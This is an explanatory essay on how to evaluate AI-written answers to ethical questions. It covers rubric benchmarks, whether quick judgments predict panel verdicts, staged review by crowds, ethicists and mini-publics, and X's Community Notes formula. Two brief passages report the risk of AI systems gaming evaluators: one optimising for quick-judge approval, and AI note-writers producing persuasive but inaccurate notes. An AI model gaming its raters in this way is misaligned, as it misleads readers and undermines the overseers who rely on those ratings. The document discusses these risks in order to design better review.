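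For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, weighted from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for something essential. If the dilemma is about a child who refuses treatment, an answer might gain points for considering how well she understands the treatment and lose points for advising the doctors to deceive her. A second expert reviewed every list of criteria.

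The researchers then tested whether the criteria could separate good reasoning from bad. For 30 dilemmas, six experts wrote arguments of low, medium and high quality, each defending a conclusion the researchers had picked at random. Five other experts wrote high-quality arguments for the opposite conclusion. An AI judge using the criteria gave better arguments higher scores. The high-quality arguments for the two opposing conclusions scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55.

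This is good evidence that experts can describe what strong reasoning looks like without deciding in advance who is right. It is less clear that their criteria would catch a subtle mistake, because an expert's deliberately bad argument may be easier to recognise than one that is bad by accident. A high score also doesn't show which conclusion is correct, since arguments for either side can earn one.

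The philosophers' lists also leave things out. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, had AI systems write their own lists of criteria for the same dilemmas. In a sample of 100, lists by the three leading models they compared covered 84% to 89% of the points in the philosophers' lists. In another comparison, with eleven models, the AI lists included 5,748 points that the philosophers had missed and left out 2,542 that the philosophers had included. The researchers had chosen the dilemmas for this comparison to favour the philosophers.

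AI systems did the matching in both comparisons. The coverage test may also have been too easy, since a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, covered 86% of the philosophers' points, more than the far more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro. An AI system can also produce many extra points without much insight. Still, one philosopher and a reviewer would probably miss some relevant considerations.

The wording of the criteria also affects scores. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting them to follow the rule raised the AI systems' scores by an average of 18.4 points. An answer could therefore fail because the expert described a good point too narrowly. A committee that uses a list of criteria should let its judges give credit for points that aren't on it.

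### Choosing questions that each judge can answer

Crowd workers are a good way to test whether people understand a policy. The hospital could give 100 of them a description of standing-to-be-wrong and ask what it requires when a nine-year-old refuses surgery on a scar. If 40 get it wrong, the policy needs rewriting, even if the idea behind it is good. Crowd workers can also say which parts they find unacceptable and why, and their reasons would help the committee more than an average score. But if they prefer one well-written answer to another, the committee shouldn't conclude that the preferred answer is more likely to be right.

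Feasibility should be a separate question, because people can prefer an answer that they don't expect to work. The best people to ask are those who would have to carry it out. A children's nurse, for example, may know better than a crowd worker or a professor how long it takes to assess a child's standing and whether anyone on a night shift could do it.

Ethicists are most useful when they write down specific objections. For example, one might notice that standing-to-be-wrong is supposed to be separate from medical risk, but that Claude's example gave a nine-year-old low standing on anything dangerous. If danger lowers her standing and also counts against her refusal, the policy counts danger twice. Other people can check this objection by reading the proposal, which they couldn't do with a mark of four out of ten.

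The same ethicist's vote on whether the child's refusal should count deserves less trust. No study has shown that ethicists reliably get such questions right, and the survey gives good reason to expect them to disagree. A committee could choose ethicists who accept different moral theories and ask each for the strongest objection to the new answer. If none of them finds a serious flaw, the answer deserves further study. If they all find the same serious flaw, that is a much better reason to reject the answer than a low score from any one of them.

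## Whether quick judgments predict slow ones

Suppose a hospital has a hundred proposed policies on children's refusals and wants a panel of twenty people to spend two eight-hour days on each. That would take 32,000 person-hours. Having twenty people spend five minutes on each policy would take about 170. If the quick verdicts predicted the slow ones well, the hospital could convene panels for only ten of the policies and save almost 90% of the work.

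Quick verdicts could be useful even if they differed from the slow ones. If quick scores are always ten points higher than slow ones, the hospital can subtract ten points. The shortcut fails only if a policy's quick score doesn't help predict its slow one.

### Rough estimates and political claims

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tried to train a program to predict slow judgments using many fast judgments and only a few slow ones. Machine-learning programs usually need thousands of examples, and a single slow judgment can take five hours of research, according to the project's web page, Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments*.

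The study used two tasks. In the Fermi task, people judged without looking anything up whether one quantity was smaller than another, for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. In the Politifact task, they judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and they could search the web. Professional fact-checkers' verdicts counted as the correct answers.

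Participants gave the probability that a claim was true, then had two chances to revise it. In the Fermi task they had 15 seconds for the first answer, another 60 for the second and another 180 for the third, or just over four minutes in all. In the Politifact task the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds, or eight minutes in all. More than 800 people made 18,577 Fermi judgments and 7,974 Politifact judgments.

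The programs had to predict each person's slow judgment, not the right answer. The researchers scored them by squared error, the square of the difference between the predicted probability and the one the person gave. They tried several methods:

- **Nearest neighbours** looks for people who answered other questions similarly.
- **Matrix factorisation** infers a few hidden traits of people and questions from the pattern of answers.
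- **Neural networks** learn such traits in a more flexible way.
- **Pooled regression** uses everyone's judgments of a question and how they change with time, but ignores who gave them and what the question is about.

The table shows average error, so lower is better. In the "few slow" columns, the researchers hid about 97% of the slow judgments during training.

| Method | Fermi, all slow | Fermi, few slow | Politifact, all slow | Politifact, few slow |
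|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.115 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Better of two neural networks | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Pooled regression | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |

The best method reduced the mean squared error by 29% on Fermi questions and 10% on Politifact ones. When few slow judgments were available, the best methods kept about two-thirds of that improvement. But even with a mean squared error of 0.098, predictions typically missed by about 31 percentage points.

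Evans and colleagues warned of three serious faults in their data. First, slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped. Second, people's accuracy varied, but at least half of them answered five questions or fewer, so the researchers couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds were equally skilled. A program therefore had little chance of learning who was good at which subject, such as geography or sport. Third, questions varied in difficulty, but each task had fewer than 2,500, too few for the programs to learn to recognise the hard ones.

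Current language models would probably help with the last fault, because they understand the questions without being trained on the task. For the other two, the researchers proposed using tasks that reward longer research and collecting many more answers from each person. The work of ethics committees already rewards longer research, since a year of hearings adds far more to a first impression than four minutes of arithmetic does.

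The researchers also found it hard to design a payment scheme that discouraged crowd workers from answering 50% to everything without tempting them to look up the Fermi answers. In the pilot, which Evans presented in *Predicting Slow Judgment* (2017), workers earned a bonus based on their squared error. For the main study, the researchers recruited volunteers who wanted to get better at judging probabilities.

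In the pilot, accuracy rose from 59% for the quickest judgments to 79% for the slowest on Fermi questions, and from 56% to 65% on Politifact ones. But people's confidence also rose, and on Politifact their squared error tended to increase with time because they became confident about wrong answers. The researchers could measure this only because both tasks had right answers. A similar study in ethics could show that quick judgments predict slow ones, but not that the slow ones are better.

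### A moral dilemma before and after discussion

Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, collected quick and slow judgments of the trolley problem from the same 119 female students in Japan. The students first had five seconds to say whether they should pull a lever to divert the trolley. They then filled in a questionnaire and answered again with no time limit. Finally, they discussed the dilemma in groups of three or four for about five minutes and answered a third time.

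The share in favour of pulling the lever fell from 52.9% to 43.7% and then to 37.0%, so the quick vote predicted the wrong final majority. But students who were keener than most on pulling the lever at first usually still were at the end. The published averages and test statistics imply a correlation of about 0.61 between students' first and last answers on a six-point scale. Someone who knew from similar dilemmas how far discussion moves a group could have corrected the quick vote.

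However, the students gave all three answers within about forty minutes and may have wanted to seem consistent. The correlation compares different people's answers to one dilemma, while the hospital needs to know whether policies that do well in a quick vote also do well with a panel. It is also unclear whether the later answers were wiser. After the discussion, students were more reluctant to take responsibility for a death, and the more reluctant ones were less likely to favour pulling the lever.

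How much discussion changes opinion varies greatly between questions. During the long weekend of deliberation in Texas, some policies lost at least half their support within one party. In 2017, a South Korean panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among members who took a side, 57.0% favoured resuming construction at the start and 59.2% did after studying the issue and deliberating for three days. The first-day survey therefore came within about two percentage points of the final result, but in Texas such a survey would have been a very poor guide to final support for those policies.

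Part of the difference may come from the arguments people hear. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), an analysis of three large deliberative polls, found that the support people voiced during discussions strongly predicted how opinions changed, especially when speakers justified their views well. Someone making a quick judgment of standing-to-be-wrong would therefore have to guess both how panel members feel now and which arguments they will hear.

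### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

The closest test of quick judgments on new ideas comes from AI research. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 researchers to propose one project each on one of seven topics about getting better results from language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 4,000 draft ideas on each topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and then ranked them. An AI system rewrote every proposal in the same style to hide whether a person or an AI wrote it.

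Seventy-nine expert reviewers spent about half an hour on each review. They gave the top-ranked AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. They rated the AI ideas slightly lower on feasibility, though that difference could easily be due to chance. Reviewers' overall scores had a correlation of 0.85 with their excitement ratings and only 0.10 with their feasibility ratings.

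In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones, assigned at random within each researcher's preferred topics. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper. They could adjust details of the experiments but not the central method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing whether each idea came from an AI or a human.

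The table compares scores for the same ideas before and after the work. The correlations show how well an idea's early score predicted its later one.

| Measure | Human: before | Human: after | Correlation | AI: before | AI: after | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.08 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 0.21 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 0.02 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 0.17 |
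| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 0.16 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −0.09 |

The AI ideas led on every measure before the work and trailed on every measure afterwards. The final differences could be due to chance when each idea counts once, but the AI ideas' larger fall is statistically clear. The early scores also poorly predicted which individual ideas would do well. With so few projects the correlations are imprecise, but the true overall correlation for AI ideas could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3, which rules out a strong positive relationship.

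The first reviewers often assumed that a proposed method would work. The later reviewers could see whether it had, and they also noticed weak comparisons with existing methods and high computing costs. Someone judging standing-to-be-wrong quickly could make a similar mistake by assuming that doctors can reliably assess a child's standing. But a panel that only deliberates wouldn't find out whether doctors can do this, so its verdict might be easier to predict than the result of a hundred hours of experiments.

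Noise in the early reviews also limited what they could predict. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two halves, the halves agreed only 56.1% of the time on whether an idea belonged near the top or the bottom, compared with 50% for guessing. More reviewers per idea would have reduced this noise.

Experts do no better when asked directly which idea will work. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, had 25 experts judge 45 pairs of research ideas, with five experts on each pair. The majority picked the more successful idea in only 22 pairs. Individual experts agreed with the majority 75% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% expected if all five had tossed coins.

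A version of GPT-4.1 trained on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs got 29 of the 45 right and scored 77% on a larger test. Without that training, the model did about as well as guessing. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) also found that records of past experiments improved models' predictions of new ones. Ethics has no archive of 6,000 answers with known results, but a hospital could build an archive of panel verdicts.

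### Forecasting the panel's verdict

The hospital could ask quick judges how likely the panel is to accept a policy, rather than what they think of it themselves. The panel then reviews a few policies chosen at random, and the judges' pay depends on how accurate their forecasts for those policies were. Because nobody knows in advance which policies the panel will review, the judges have a reason to forecast carefully on all of them. AI systems can make forecasts in the same way and learn from each verdict.

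The usual scoring rule is squared error. If a forecaster gives a probability q that the panel will accept, the penalty is (1 − q)² if it accepts and q² if it rejects. Suppose the true chance is 70%:

| Forecast | Penalty if the panel accepts | Penalty if it rejects | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

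Forecasters always do best under this penalty by reporting the probability they believe. If the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the average penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p.

The rule encourages honest forecasts more than careful reading. Suppose the hospital pays £10 minus £10 times the penalty for each policy that reaches the panel, and one policy in ten does. A forecaster who read a policy carefully and worked out the true chance of 70% would earn, on average, only 4p more per policy than one who wrote 50% without reading it. Evans and colleagues had much the same problem with their crowd workers. Larger payments would help, but forecasters' earnings would then depend heavily on which policies the draw picked.

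The rule also rewards forecasters for predicting the panel's verdict, even when they think that verdict is wrong. If a forecaster is certain that standing-to-be-wrong is the right policy but thinks there is an 80% chance that the panel will reject it, she should forecast a 20% chance of acceptance. In the 2018 study, Evans and colleagues checked how a program would do if it knew every right answer and predicted that everyone would give that answer with full confidence. Its error was 0.216 on Fermi questions and 0.242 on Politifact ones, much worse than always predicting 50%.

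Accurate forecasts will also reproduce any prejudice the panel has, for example against unfamiliar ideas. The hospital should hide the forecasts from the panel, or members may simply follow them.

An AI could forecast the result of a deliberation by simulating it, but there is evidence against relying on this. Jang and colleagues had six language models play members of the Korean panel, using 498 real survey records for each model. After the simulated discussions, all six produced majorities for stopping construction, although the real panel favoured resuming it. In their other tests on Korean policy questions, 35% to 50% of the simulated citizens changed sides, but about as many did so when they couldn't see what the others wrote. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), simulated discussion seldom changed anyone's initial preference. How often simulated people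 change their minds seems to depend more on how researchers set up the simulation than on the arguments.

All six models gave the real Korean outcome when Jang and colleagues asked them directly, but that outcome was already in their training data. A fair test of direct forecasts needs questions on which nobody has reached a verdict yet.

The hospital also has to divide its budget between forecasters and panels. *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel* discusses this choice for forecasts of what a trusted judge will say in ten years, and tentatively suggests spending little on the judging. That seems plausible once forecasters know a panel well, but at the start they need enough verdicts to learn from.

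### An experiment on ethical questions

Researchers could test quick judgments on ethics directly. They might choose twenty open ethical questions and prepare three one-page answers to each, one familiar (such as a fixed age limit), one new, and one written by an AI system to score well with quick judges. The third kind matters because, as Evans warned, a system that optimises for an easily collected signal may do well at first but will eventually stop producing answers that hold up under slow judgment.

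1. Fifty crowd workers give each answer one minute, and ten ethicists give it ten minutes. They score it themselves and also forecast how likely a panel is to accept it. AI systems make forecasts too.
2. Two separate panels of twelve new people spend a day on each answer, without seeing any scores or forecasts. They hear objections, question experts and vote.
3. A comparison group reads the same material alone for the same length of time. Another gives a quick verdict twice, a week apart, with no new information.
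4. Forecasters see the verdicts on half the questions and update their forecasts for the other half.

The panels would take about 11,500 hours, or $288,000 at $25 an hour. If the quick and slow scores for sixty answers had a correlation of 0.5, the true correlation would likely be between about 0.28 and 0.67. With 24 answers, the number of AI projects Si and colleagues followed up, the range would be 0.12 to 0.75. Twenty answers of each kind would reveal only large differences between the kinds, so a second round might be necessary.

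The second panel shows how well quick scores could be expected to predict a panel's votes. If two panels' votes on the same answers have a correlation of only 0.6, quick scores that have a correlation of 0.5 with a panel's votes predict them nearly as well as another panel would. Quick scores with a correlation of 0.1 are almost useless when the panels' correlation is 0.9. The comparison groups show whether people change their verdicts because of the discussion, the reading or ordinary inconsistency.

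The most useful comparison is between how well quick judgments predict slow ones for familiar answers and for new ones. Quick judges might predict the panels' verdicts on age limits well but miss the new answers that panels come to like after a day of argument. In that case, the hospital could rely on quick verdicts for age limits but would still need a panel for ideas like standing-to-be-wrong.

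## How a staged review works

In a staged review, quick judges screen all the answers, and slower, more thorough judges examine the few that remain. This is useful when, for example, a hospital has a thousand AI-written answers about children's refusals of treatment, which is too many to convene a panel for each, but can't rely on quick verdicts alone.

Google's Project 10^100 shows how slow a review can be when people have to read everything. In 2008, Google asked the public for ideas that would help as many people as possible and set aside $10 million for the best. It received more than 150,000 ideas, which over 3,000 employees reviewed, or about fifty ideas per employee (*Announcing Project 10^100 idea themes*, 2009). Google had promised a list of 100 finalists in January 2009, then moved the date to 17 March (CIO, *Google swamped with ideas to change the world*). Voting opened on 24 September.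 The delay was about eight months by the dates in *Google's Project 10 to the 100* (Jason, 2009), though *HybridEval* (Mesbah, Arous and colleagues, 2023) puts it at over nine. Google announced the five winning projects nearly two years after submissions closed (Twohill, 2010).

Google put broad themes to the vote instead of individual ideas. That made voting manageable, but it would be a bad way to handle new ethical answers, because a specific answer like standing-to-be-wrong would be lost in a broad theme such as "give children more say".

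The design below uses four kinds of judges. Researchers have tried most of its parts separately, but the whole sequence is untested on ethical questions.

| Judges | Task | Person-hours per answer | What they can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and AI critics | Find copies, contradictions and earlier versions | Almost none | An answer that is consistent, original and wrong |
| Ten crowd workers | Apply the answer to test cases and point out obvious harms | 1.3 | Hidden premises and practical difficulties |
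| Three ethicists | Find known objections and hidden premises | 6 | Assumptions that most ethicists share |
| Mini-public of twenty | Decide whether they could live with the consequences | 320 | The interests of people who aren't there |

The hours assume eight minutes per crowd worker, two hours per ethicist and two eight-hour days for the mini-public.

### Software and AI critics

A program first removes near-copies, which made up most of the research ideas that Claude wrote for Si and colleagues. An AI critic then compares each remaining answer with published work. For "standing-to-be-wrong", it should find two earlier ideas, dignity of risk and the right to an open future. When an answer resembles earlier work, the ethicists can start from the objections to that work, but the resemblance is no reason to reject the answer.

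The critic also looks for contradictions, and might notice that Claude's proposal counts danger twice. Claude can then correct the proposal before the hospital pays anyone to read it.

Software could also score the answers, at least to screen out weak ones. *Can AI Help in Crowdsourcing?* tested this on 4,191 ideas from 21 contests run by large companies. The best model could remove 44% of the ideas while losing only 14% of those the contests' experts considered good. That was easily enough for the platform's clients, since its director said they would accept losing 15% of the good ideas to remove a quarter of the pool. However, no model could match the experts at choosing the best ideas.

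The screening worked partly by removing ideas with atypical wording. This can make sense for new products, because an idea that many people have independently may meet a common need. In ethics, it would tend to keep familiar answers and remove unfamiliar ones, regardless of their quality.

AI judges may also undervalue answers that change the question. In Choi and colleagues' moral dilemmas, people chose a human-written reframed option 25.6% of the time, compared with 15.0% for AI judges. The software should therefore reject only copies and answers with a contradiction that nobody can repair, and people should make the other decisions.

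### Crowd workers

Each crowd worker reads a half-page description of the standing-to-be-wrong policy, which includes no argument for it, and applies the policy to three cases. In one case, a fourteen-year-old girl with diabetes refuses insulin. The worker writes down what the policy requires in each case and whether anything about the result seems clearly harmful.

*Quality Control for Crowd Workers and for Language Models* describes a way to score written replies without an answer key, by how much workers agree with each other. The method assumes that each question has one correct answer. If the policy is clear, there is one correct answer to what it requires for the girl who refuses insulin, but there may not be one to whether that requirement is acceptable. On the second question, the method would penalise a worker who was the only one to notice a problem.

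Crowds seem better at finding bad ideas than good ones. *High-Speed Idea Filtering with the Bag of Lemons* (Klein, 2015) reports an experiment with 48 ideas for making a university research lab more productive. An expert committee had already judged 19 of them good. Three groups of about twenty current and former lab members tried to identify those 19 and were paid for accuracy. The first group rated every idea from 1 to 5. Members of the second gave ten "stars" to the ideas they thought most likely to be excellent, and those in the third gave ten "lemons" to the ideas they thought least likely to be.

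| Method | Accuracy | Average time per person |
|---|---|---|
| Rate every idea | 0.74 | 75 minutes |
| Ten stars for the best | 0.62 | 25 minutes |
| Ten lemons for the worst | 0.89 | 24 minutes |

Accuracy here is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen good idea above a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing would score 0.5. Klein's explanation is that an idea has to do well on every criterion to be excellent, but one serious flaw is enough to make it bad. For example, a lab member who knew nothing about costs could still spot an idea that nobody would use.

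The hospital could likewise give workers batches of about fifty answers and ask which are worst. But the earlier result comes from one small experiment, whose participants knew the lab well. Good ideas also made up 40% of the list, and they may be much rarer among AI answers to an open ethical question. Workers might pick an answer as one of the worst just because it is unfamiliar, so they should have to name its flaw.

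Crowd workers can also be too generous. Mesbah and colleagues had 49 crowd workers and two professional designers rate 281 ideas for tackling social problems, such as how to support people who care for a relative with dementia. The workers gave higher ratings and were more enthusiastic about original ideas with no clear source of money. They might similarly approve of standing-to-be-wrong without asking who would have time to assess each child.

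The researchers then built a program that estimated how reliable and how generous each worker's ratings were. It combined those ratings with the text of the ideas and matched the experts' performance using a third of the expert ratings. A hospital could likewise have its ethicists correct the crowd's ratings on a sample of answers, although ethicists may disagree more about right and wrong than designers do about design.

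### Ethicists

The hospital chooses three ethicists who accept different moral theories and asks them for objections instead of votes. One might object that the right to an open future can support the opposite conclusion, because adults are supposed to keep a child's options open and a child who dies of her mistake has none. Another might notice that the argument depends on an unstated assumption that clinicians can assess a child's standing without being swayed by whether they agree with her.

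The AI system can reply to the ethicists' objections. The answer fails if the system has no good reply to an objection that all three ethicists consider serious. Otherwise, the answer and the objections go to the mini-public.

Ethicists can miss assumptions that are common in their profession. For example, all three might assume that refusing is the individual patient's decision, while many of the hospital's families think the whole family should decide.

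A committee's slower review stages won't necessarily make fewer mistakes, even if they involve more expertise. At scientific journals, for example, editors reject many papers at a glance and send the rest to expert reviewers. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* found that, at the average journal, papers that later became highly cited were 23% as likely as ordinary papers to have been rejected at a glance and 41% as likely to have been rejected after review. The quick stage was therefore better at sparing them. The reviewers may have had the harder task, since editors had already removed the most obvious failures. Citations also measure influence rather than truth.

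### A mini-public

Twenty people chosen by lot spend two days reviewing "standing-to-be-wrong". They read the ethicists' objections and the AI system's replies. They also hear from a children's nurse, a hospital lawyer and adults whose doctors overrode their refusals when they were children.

The reviewers work out what accepting the answer would mean. They consider whether they could accept that a child will occasionally die after doctors honour a refusal of treatment that they would override today, and whether they would accept different treatment for two children with the same illness because one has more standing. They can approve the policy with conditions, such as requiring two clinicians to assess each child separately.

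This stage takes by far the most time, and the 320 hours don't include the time of the organisers or witnesses. The group may still share the prejudices of its time, and it probably includes no children. Only a trial could show whether nurses would apply the policy consistently.

### What the stages let through

Suppose software leaves 1,000 distinct answers, of which 20 are good. The table shows what happens if each later stage makes its mistakes independently.

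| Stage | Good answers kept | Bad answers passed | Good left | Bad left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 20 | 980 |
| Crowd workers | 80% | 20% | 16 | 196 |
| Ethicists | 75% | 10% | 12 | 20 |
| Mini-public | 80% | 10% | 10 | 2 |

The share of good answers rises from one in fifty at the start to about five in six at the end. The review takes roughly 12,700 person-hours, compared with 320,000 for convening a mini-public for every answer.

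The percentages are assumptions, but the most doubtful assumption is that the stages make mistakes independently. Crowd workers may accept a bad answer because it is beautifully written, and ethicists may accept it for the same reason. Suppose each later stage accepts half the bad answers it receives. Then the ethicists accept 98 of the 196 bad answers that the crowd accepted, and the mini-public accepts 49 of those. The same 10 good answers survive, but only one accepted answer in six is good. The review also costs far more, because the mini-public has to examine 110 answers instead of 32.

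Either way, the review loses about half of the good answers. That may not matter if the hospital needs only one decent policy and any of the twenty would do. But if one answer is much better than the rest, it has only a 48% chance of surviving.

The hospital could tell the crowd workers to be more lenient. If they passed 95% of good answers and 50% of bad ones, and the later stages worked as in the table, about 11 good and 5 bad answers would get through every stage. The hospital would end up with about two more good answers and three more bad ones, for almost twice as many hours of work.

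### Keeping the same answer from fooling everyone

The best protection against shared mistakes is to use judges with different weaknesses. Showing them different material also helps. Crowd workers see only what the policy does in test cases. Ethicists see the argument as a list of numbered premises. The mini-public hears witnesses and a case for each side. An answer that relies on one moving paragraph about a frightened child then has to pass two of the three stages without it.

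Reviewers at each stage should not see the scores from earlier stages. Because of the selection effect, an answer that reaches the ethicists got there partly through luck, and they might overlook a flaw if they saw a high crowd score. The hospital should also put all the answers in the same style and hide who wrote them, since knowing the author changed readers' preferences in the experiment with letters to The Ethicist.

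Every answer should also get the same number of judges. An open website won't ensure this automatically, because answers that appear early collect more ratings.

### Checking what the review threw away

A hospital can discover that it wrongly accepted an answer when the resulting policy goes wrong, but it won't discover that it wrongly rejected one unless it checks. It should therefore send a random sample of rejected answers on to the next stage.

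Lawyers already do something similar in large lawsuits, where they use keywords or software to find the relevant documents among huge numbers of irrelevant ones. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* describes a case in which a court approved an "elusion test", where people read a random sample of the discarded documents to check for relevant ones the search had missed. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR* gives an example in which a sample of 1,078 discarded documents includes three relevant ones. The lawyers can be 95% confident that the whole discard pile contains between 60 and 810 relevant documents.

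The test is harder to use in ethics. In the example above, crowd workers reject 788 answers, only four of which are good. A random sample of 50 would contain no good answer 77% of the time, so the hospital would have to pool samples from many reviews.

Ethicists and mini-publics also make mistakes about answers, whereas a lawyer can usually tell whether a document is relevant by reading it. If all 788 rejected answers went through the two later stages, about two good ones would pass, along with about eight bad ones. So most of the answers that seemed wrongly rejected would be bad ones that the later judges wrongly passed. A second mini-public could recheck the answers that passed. If its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about two good answers and one bad one would remain.

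### Written reasons and a paid opponent

Judges should write down why they reject an answer. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* cites research in which several editors of the same journal screened the same papers and agreed only modestly, because criteria such as novelty mean different things to different editors. A reason such as "not convincing" would likewise mean different things to different judges.

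Suppose two crowd workers reject standing-to-be-wrong. One writes that it would let any nine-year-old refuse antibiotics for meningitis, which is a misreading, so the committee can discount that vote. The other writes that a child with high standing might blame herself if her choice goes badly, which is a serious objection the ethicists may not have thought of.

Recording the reasons for a decision also saves work later. In *Human computation requires and enables a new approach to ethical review*, Vepřek, Seymour and Michelucci (2020) proposed a staged review for research projects that rely on online volunteers. An expert helps researchers with clear cases and calls in community members when the guidelines don't settle a question. The issues, discussion and solutions are kept in a public record so that similar projects don't have to start again. The three had begun to build this process into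 a platform called Civium.

Finally, the hospital should pay someone to attack each answer that reaches the later stages. It is better to pay for each flaw that other judges confirm than for each rejection, because an opponent paid for rejections will attack good answers as hard as bad ones. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, suggest using AI debate in this way to help people who check facts on social media. An opponent of standing-to-be-wrong might give two clinicians the same child's file and show that they disagree about her standing, and the mini-public would learn more from that than from a clever speech.

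### AI-written notes on X

The social media platform X already runs a staged review of AI writing on a large scale, though for facts rather than ethics. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows the public only those that score as helpful under its formula. AI systems have also been able to propose notes since September 2025, but only people rate them.

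*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes X's own AI writer. The table shows what happened to the largest group of posts the AI writer considered, over four weeks in June 2026.

| Step | Posts remaining |
|---|---|
| Users have questioned the post | 682,889 |
| A first filter predicts that a note could succeed | 116,649 |
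| The AI drafts a note | 76,787 |
| The note passes further AI checks and goes to raters | 8,981 |
| Raters find the note helpful | 946 |

The first filter removed 83% of the posts. The group included 73.4% of all posts on which people had written a helpful note before filtering, and 55.8% afterwards, so the filter lost about a quarter of those it received. This is close to the first stage in the arithmetic above, which keeps 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones.

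X could measure this loss because people can write a note on any post, including one that the filter rejected. A hospital could do something similar by letting nurses and patients put rejected answers forward for review. Their choices wouldn't be random, so the hospital would still need the random sample.

X's AI writer produced 52% of the notes that X showed to the public but used only 22% of the raters' work, partly because a program deletes notes that are doing badly after as few as three ratings. Deleting answers this early would be dangerous for new ethical answers, since the first three people to read one might just find it odd.

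The AI writer and several of the filters also share a weakness, because X trained them on what raters had found helpful in the past. Those filters can catch notes that raters would dislike, but they can't catch a false note that raters would like. Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes, had warned that AI systems might learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of the notes it examined about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, but that study predates the AI writers.

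In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested their own AI writer by comparing its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated the AI notes higher on average, but only 13% of the AI notes reached the public, compared with 18% of the human ones. The AI could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings, and the formula holds back notes with few ratings.

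Raters were also more likely to say that an AI note wasn't needed, often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. An AI system could make a similar mistake in a hospital by solving a problem that doctors and families don't have. Nobody would notice unless a judge had to say whether the answer was needed.

### The formula that rewards agreement between opponents

Until March 2022, the majority decided which notes counted as helpful. X, then called Twitter, replaced this with a formula that favours notes with support from people who usually disagree, as Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, document. Raters choose "helpful" (1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "not helpful" (0). The formula predicts each rating as a sum:

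rating = general tendency + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The program estimates all these quantities from the pattern of ratings. Raters who tend to like the same notes get similar viewpoint numbers. If a note is popular with only one camp, the program attributes much of that popularity to the note's slant and counts the rest as helpfulness. X's basic rule is to publish a note if its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its slant is between −0.5 and 0.5 (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*).

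Suppose one camp has 70 raters with a viewpoint of +1, and the other has 30 with a viewpoint of −1. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the general tendency and leniency add up to 0.2 for every rater.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating in the larger camp | 1 | 0.65 |
| Average rating in the smaller camp | 0 | 0.65 |
| Average of all 100 ratings | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.45 |
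| Slant | 0.50 | 0 |
| Published? | No | Yes |

Note A has the higher average, but the formula publishes Note B. In this simplified version, the result would be the same if the larger camp had 99 members and the smaller had one.

This protects readers from notes that appeal only to the majority, but it rejects many good notes. Between 2021 and early 2025, X published only 8.3% of submitted notes. *Community Notes* (2025) cites a report on election misinformation in which 74% of accurate notes failed to win enough agreement. Truong and colleagues ran the formula on simulated ratings, where they knew which notes were truly helpful. With realistic numbers of notes and raters, it suppressed over 40% of the helpful ones. In a smaller test where every rater rated every note, it suppressed only 1.3%. Other settings differed between the tests, but the gap is a good reason to have the same people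 rate every answer in a batch.

Hostile raters can make the losses much worse. In the simulations, when about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, none of the helpful notes were published. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that low ratings from people with opposing views also help explain why some notes disappear after publication.

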